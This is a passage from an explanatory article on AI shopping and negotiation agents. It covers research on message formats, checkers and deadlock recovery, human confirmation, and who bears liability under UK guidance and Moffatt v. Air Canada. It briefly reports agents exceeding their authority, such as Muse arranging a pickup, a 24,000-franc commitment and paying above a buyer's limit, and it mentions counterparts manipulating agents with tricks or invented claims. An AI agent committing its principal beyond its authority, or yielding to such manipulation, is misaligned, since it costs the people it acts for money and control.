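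In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao tested how much such a format helps. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One valued each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Together they earn the maximum of 400 points if each gets all of the good it prefers, but 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods evenly.

The agents negotiated in free text, in a fixed format, or in a fixed format with a checker. The checker is a program that inspects each message before delivery and returns it to the sender if it breaks a rule, such as by claiming more units than are available. Each of two Llama models bargained against a copy of itself 30 times in each condition, for a total of 180 runs. The table shows the average share of the 400 points in the runs that ended in a recorded agreement, with the standard deviation in brackets.

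| Model | Free text | Fixed format | Fixed format with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

Every negotiation in the fixed format ended in agreement, as did nearly all of those in free text. The smaller model's deals were hardly better than an even split, with or without the format. The format improved the larger model's deals by about seven percentage points, and adding the checker did not improve them further.

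Albayaydh and Zhao think the checker's clearest benefit is more predictable results. The standard deviation of the smaller model's results was 10.2 points with free text, rose to 15.2 with the format alone, and fell to 8.3 with the checker, so the improvement over free text was modest. The larger model's drop from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be chance with 30 runs.

The free-text transcripts show the confusion that a format prevents. One agent added the word "ACCEPT" to its own counter-offer, so it is unclear whether anyone had agreed. In two other runs the agents did agree, but the software recorded a failure because "ACCEPT" was missing or on the wrong line. A buyer could lose her chair after such an error, despite the agreed price.

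A correctly formatted bid can still be a bad one. The researchers also ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always the best choice. For an item worth 90 to the bidder, the larger model bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller model did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. A coded limit of 90 would have blocked the bid of 100, which would have lost money if a rival had bid 95.

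It is hard to write rules for the checker that don't also catch ordinary haggling. One rule requires an agent to give a reason if it worsens its own terms twice in a row, which a chair buyer does when she raises her bid from $48 to $50 and then to $52.

The checker also can't detect manipulation in a correctly formatted message, as Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge. They did not measure how much time or computing the checker adds, and they never paired two different models. A strict format can make deals fail, as happened when the small DeepSeek model kept adding an amount to its acceptance. A person selling a chair online may not know that only the acceptance command counts.

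### Ending a deadlock

A cap on the number of rounds stops endless talks, but if a deal was possible, the buyer still misses it, only sooner. The cap also gives a manipulative seller fewer turns, although he may be able to open a new chat. If the cap is too low, it ends talks that would have succeeded.

To rescue a deal, the software has to detect the deadlock and try something else. The two cautious agents in the earlier example stalled at a bid of $40.50 and an asking price of $64.75. Once the buyer's software detects that the offers have almost stopped changing, it could bid the midpoint, $52.63, which a seller with a limit of $40 has good reason to accept. But a seller who learns this rule can hold out at $78 and raise the midpoint to $59.25.

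*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, from October 2026, describes a 30-run test of automatic recovery against a simulated counterpart whose acceptance condition the designers knew. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and were trying to get a sales meeting with a crypto fund executive, not to agree on a price. Claude Haiku 4.5 worded the executive's replies, but code searched each message for certain phrases to decide whether to grant the meeting.

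The researchers compared six set-ups, with five runs each. In the last three, the executive demanded that the agents use a link to a confidentiality agreement, but their rules forbade this. The agents rightly did not comply, and the talks stalled.

| Set-up | Meetings granted | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents that draft messages and vote | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| With written rules and a directing agent | 1 of 5 | 28 |
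| With a reviewing model and a format check as well | 2 of 5 | 32 |
| Forbidden demand, no recovery | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| Forbidden demand, recovery message written by a model | 5 of 5, all with the prepared message instead | 27 |
| Forbidden demand, prepared recovery message | 5 of 5 | 24 |

The researchers had predicted that the rules and the directing agent would reduce the average number of model calls by at least 40%, but the data did not support this. The three runs that succeeded without recovery all did so on the first message and used few calls. The other runs with rules needed 17% to 38% more calls than the runs without rules.

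The software detected the deadlock in all 15 runs with the forbidden demand. To recover, it deleted the agents' record of the conversation and sent a prepared message, and the executive granted the meeting every time. The comparison with the set-up without recovery is uneven, because there the software ended each run as soon as it detected the deadlock, so the agents never got another try. The prepared message also contained every phrase that the executive's code required. Deleting the record can't have contributed to these meetings, because the message was the same whatever the record contained.

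So the test shows that software can recognise a known deadlock and apply a known solution without extra model calls. But someone selling a chair doesn't tell buyers which phrases will make him lower his price.

All five recovery messages written by the model failed the code's check for required phrases, although a reviewing model had approved four of them. The software sent the prepared message instead. Some of the five might have worked, because the instructions had left out one of the requirements and the check was stricter than the executive's own rule. Still, a developer who needs exact wording should check it with code rather than a second model.

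These limits do not help with learning agents whose policies never stop changing. A cap ends one negotiation, but the agents' policies may have changed again by the start of the next.

### Asking before committing

Confirmation can stop errors that the other measures can't, because the principal knows things that nobody wrote into the code. It could have prevented the pickup that Muse arranged and the 24,000-franc commitment in Davos. It also catches anomalies such as a bid above the asking price, which most people would question.

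The content of an approval request matters as much as whether the agent makes one. Muse asked a columnist at The Business Times whether it should phone his internet provider, but permission to call doesn't include permission to accept a contract. A buyer who sees only "Chair, $59, confirm?" can check the price against her limit but can't tell that the seller would have taken $52. A useful request would also show the seller's previous offers, any promises made in the chat and the prices of similar chairs.

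Each request for confirmation takes time, and a seller may find another customer while the agent waits. If a mistake has probability *p* and costs *L*, and checking costs *c*, then checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* exceeds *c*, assuming the person catches every mistake. With a failure rate of 0.5%, checking a sale that could lose $20 saves an average of 10 cents, too little to justify a minute of someone's time. At the same rate, checking a commitment of 24,000 francs saves an average of 120 francs.

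People don't catch every mistake, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that they may become worse at detecting errors if they delegate for long periods. For now, many shoppers are cautious. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

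The buyer can also lose her claim to compensation by confirming a wrong order. Media Drum World points out that she may then find it harder to argue that the mistake was not hers.

### Who pays for a bad deal

UK regulators hold a business responsible for how its AI agent deals with consumers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) compares the agent to an employee and applies the same responsibility even if another company built it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

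A Canadian case applied a similar principle to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the same website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said.

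In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) rejected this argument, which he read as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The case concerned a misstatement, not a negotiation, but it matters for agents that keep binding offers separate from chat. The chatbot's message cost the airline money even though it was not a binding offer in any format. A shop whose agent misinforms buyers in the chat can't count on the offer format to protect it from liability.

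The decision has a narrow reach, partly because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, which doesn't set binding precedent. Air Canada failed to submit the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers did not have to decide whether those terms could have protected the airline. Moffatt also had to show reasonable reliance on the chatbot, which would probably be hard for a buyer who invented a treaty on chair prices to get a shop's agent to sell at a loss.

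The law is less clear when the agent works for the consumer. The CMA's report on agentic AI describes a hypothetical service that negotiates offers for its customers. Possible safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. The report recommends this liability for such a service but does not find that the provider already has to pay.

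For now, liability for an agent's mistakes depends largely on the provider's terms. In *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability*, written for Politico, Bambridge (2026) compared Muse's UK and US terms and concluded that Meta is liable for more mistakes in the UK. According to El Balad's Arabic report on the comparison, *بوليتيكو*, the US terms cap Meta's liability at $250, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. The UK terms have no cap but make Meta responsible only if it fails to use reasonable skill and care.

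Either set of terms could in principle cover the $6 the chair buyer loses at $66, but few people would pursue a claim that small. For a commitment of 24,000 francs, a $250 cap would leave the customer with about 99% of the loss.

No court has yet decided what reasonable skill and care requires of an AI agent. If an agent pays $66 despite a written limit of $60, that looks like a breach, but paying $59 when $52 was possible might not be. A provider could also argue that it took reasonable care but an attacker found a new trick, which is plausible as long as nobody can train a model to resist every attack.

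According to Media Drum World, the consumer organisation Which? does not yet know whether UK refund rules for card payments cover purchases made through an AI platform. Downes writes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know about agentic AI* that it is also unclear who is responsible when an agent directs a shopper to a fraudulent retailer. The Law Commission has proposed including software in the UK's product liability rules, which could make developers liable for some kinds of harm without proof of carelessness.

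Sellers face risks as well. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA has asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent and what liabilities this could create. Similarly, if the chair seller agrees in good faith to sell for $66 and the buyer then explains that her agent had no authority to go above $60, one of them has to bear the loss. Neither the CMA's guidance nor *Moffatt* settles whether he can hold her to the deal.
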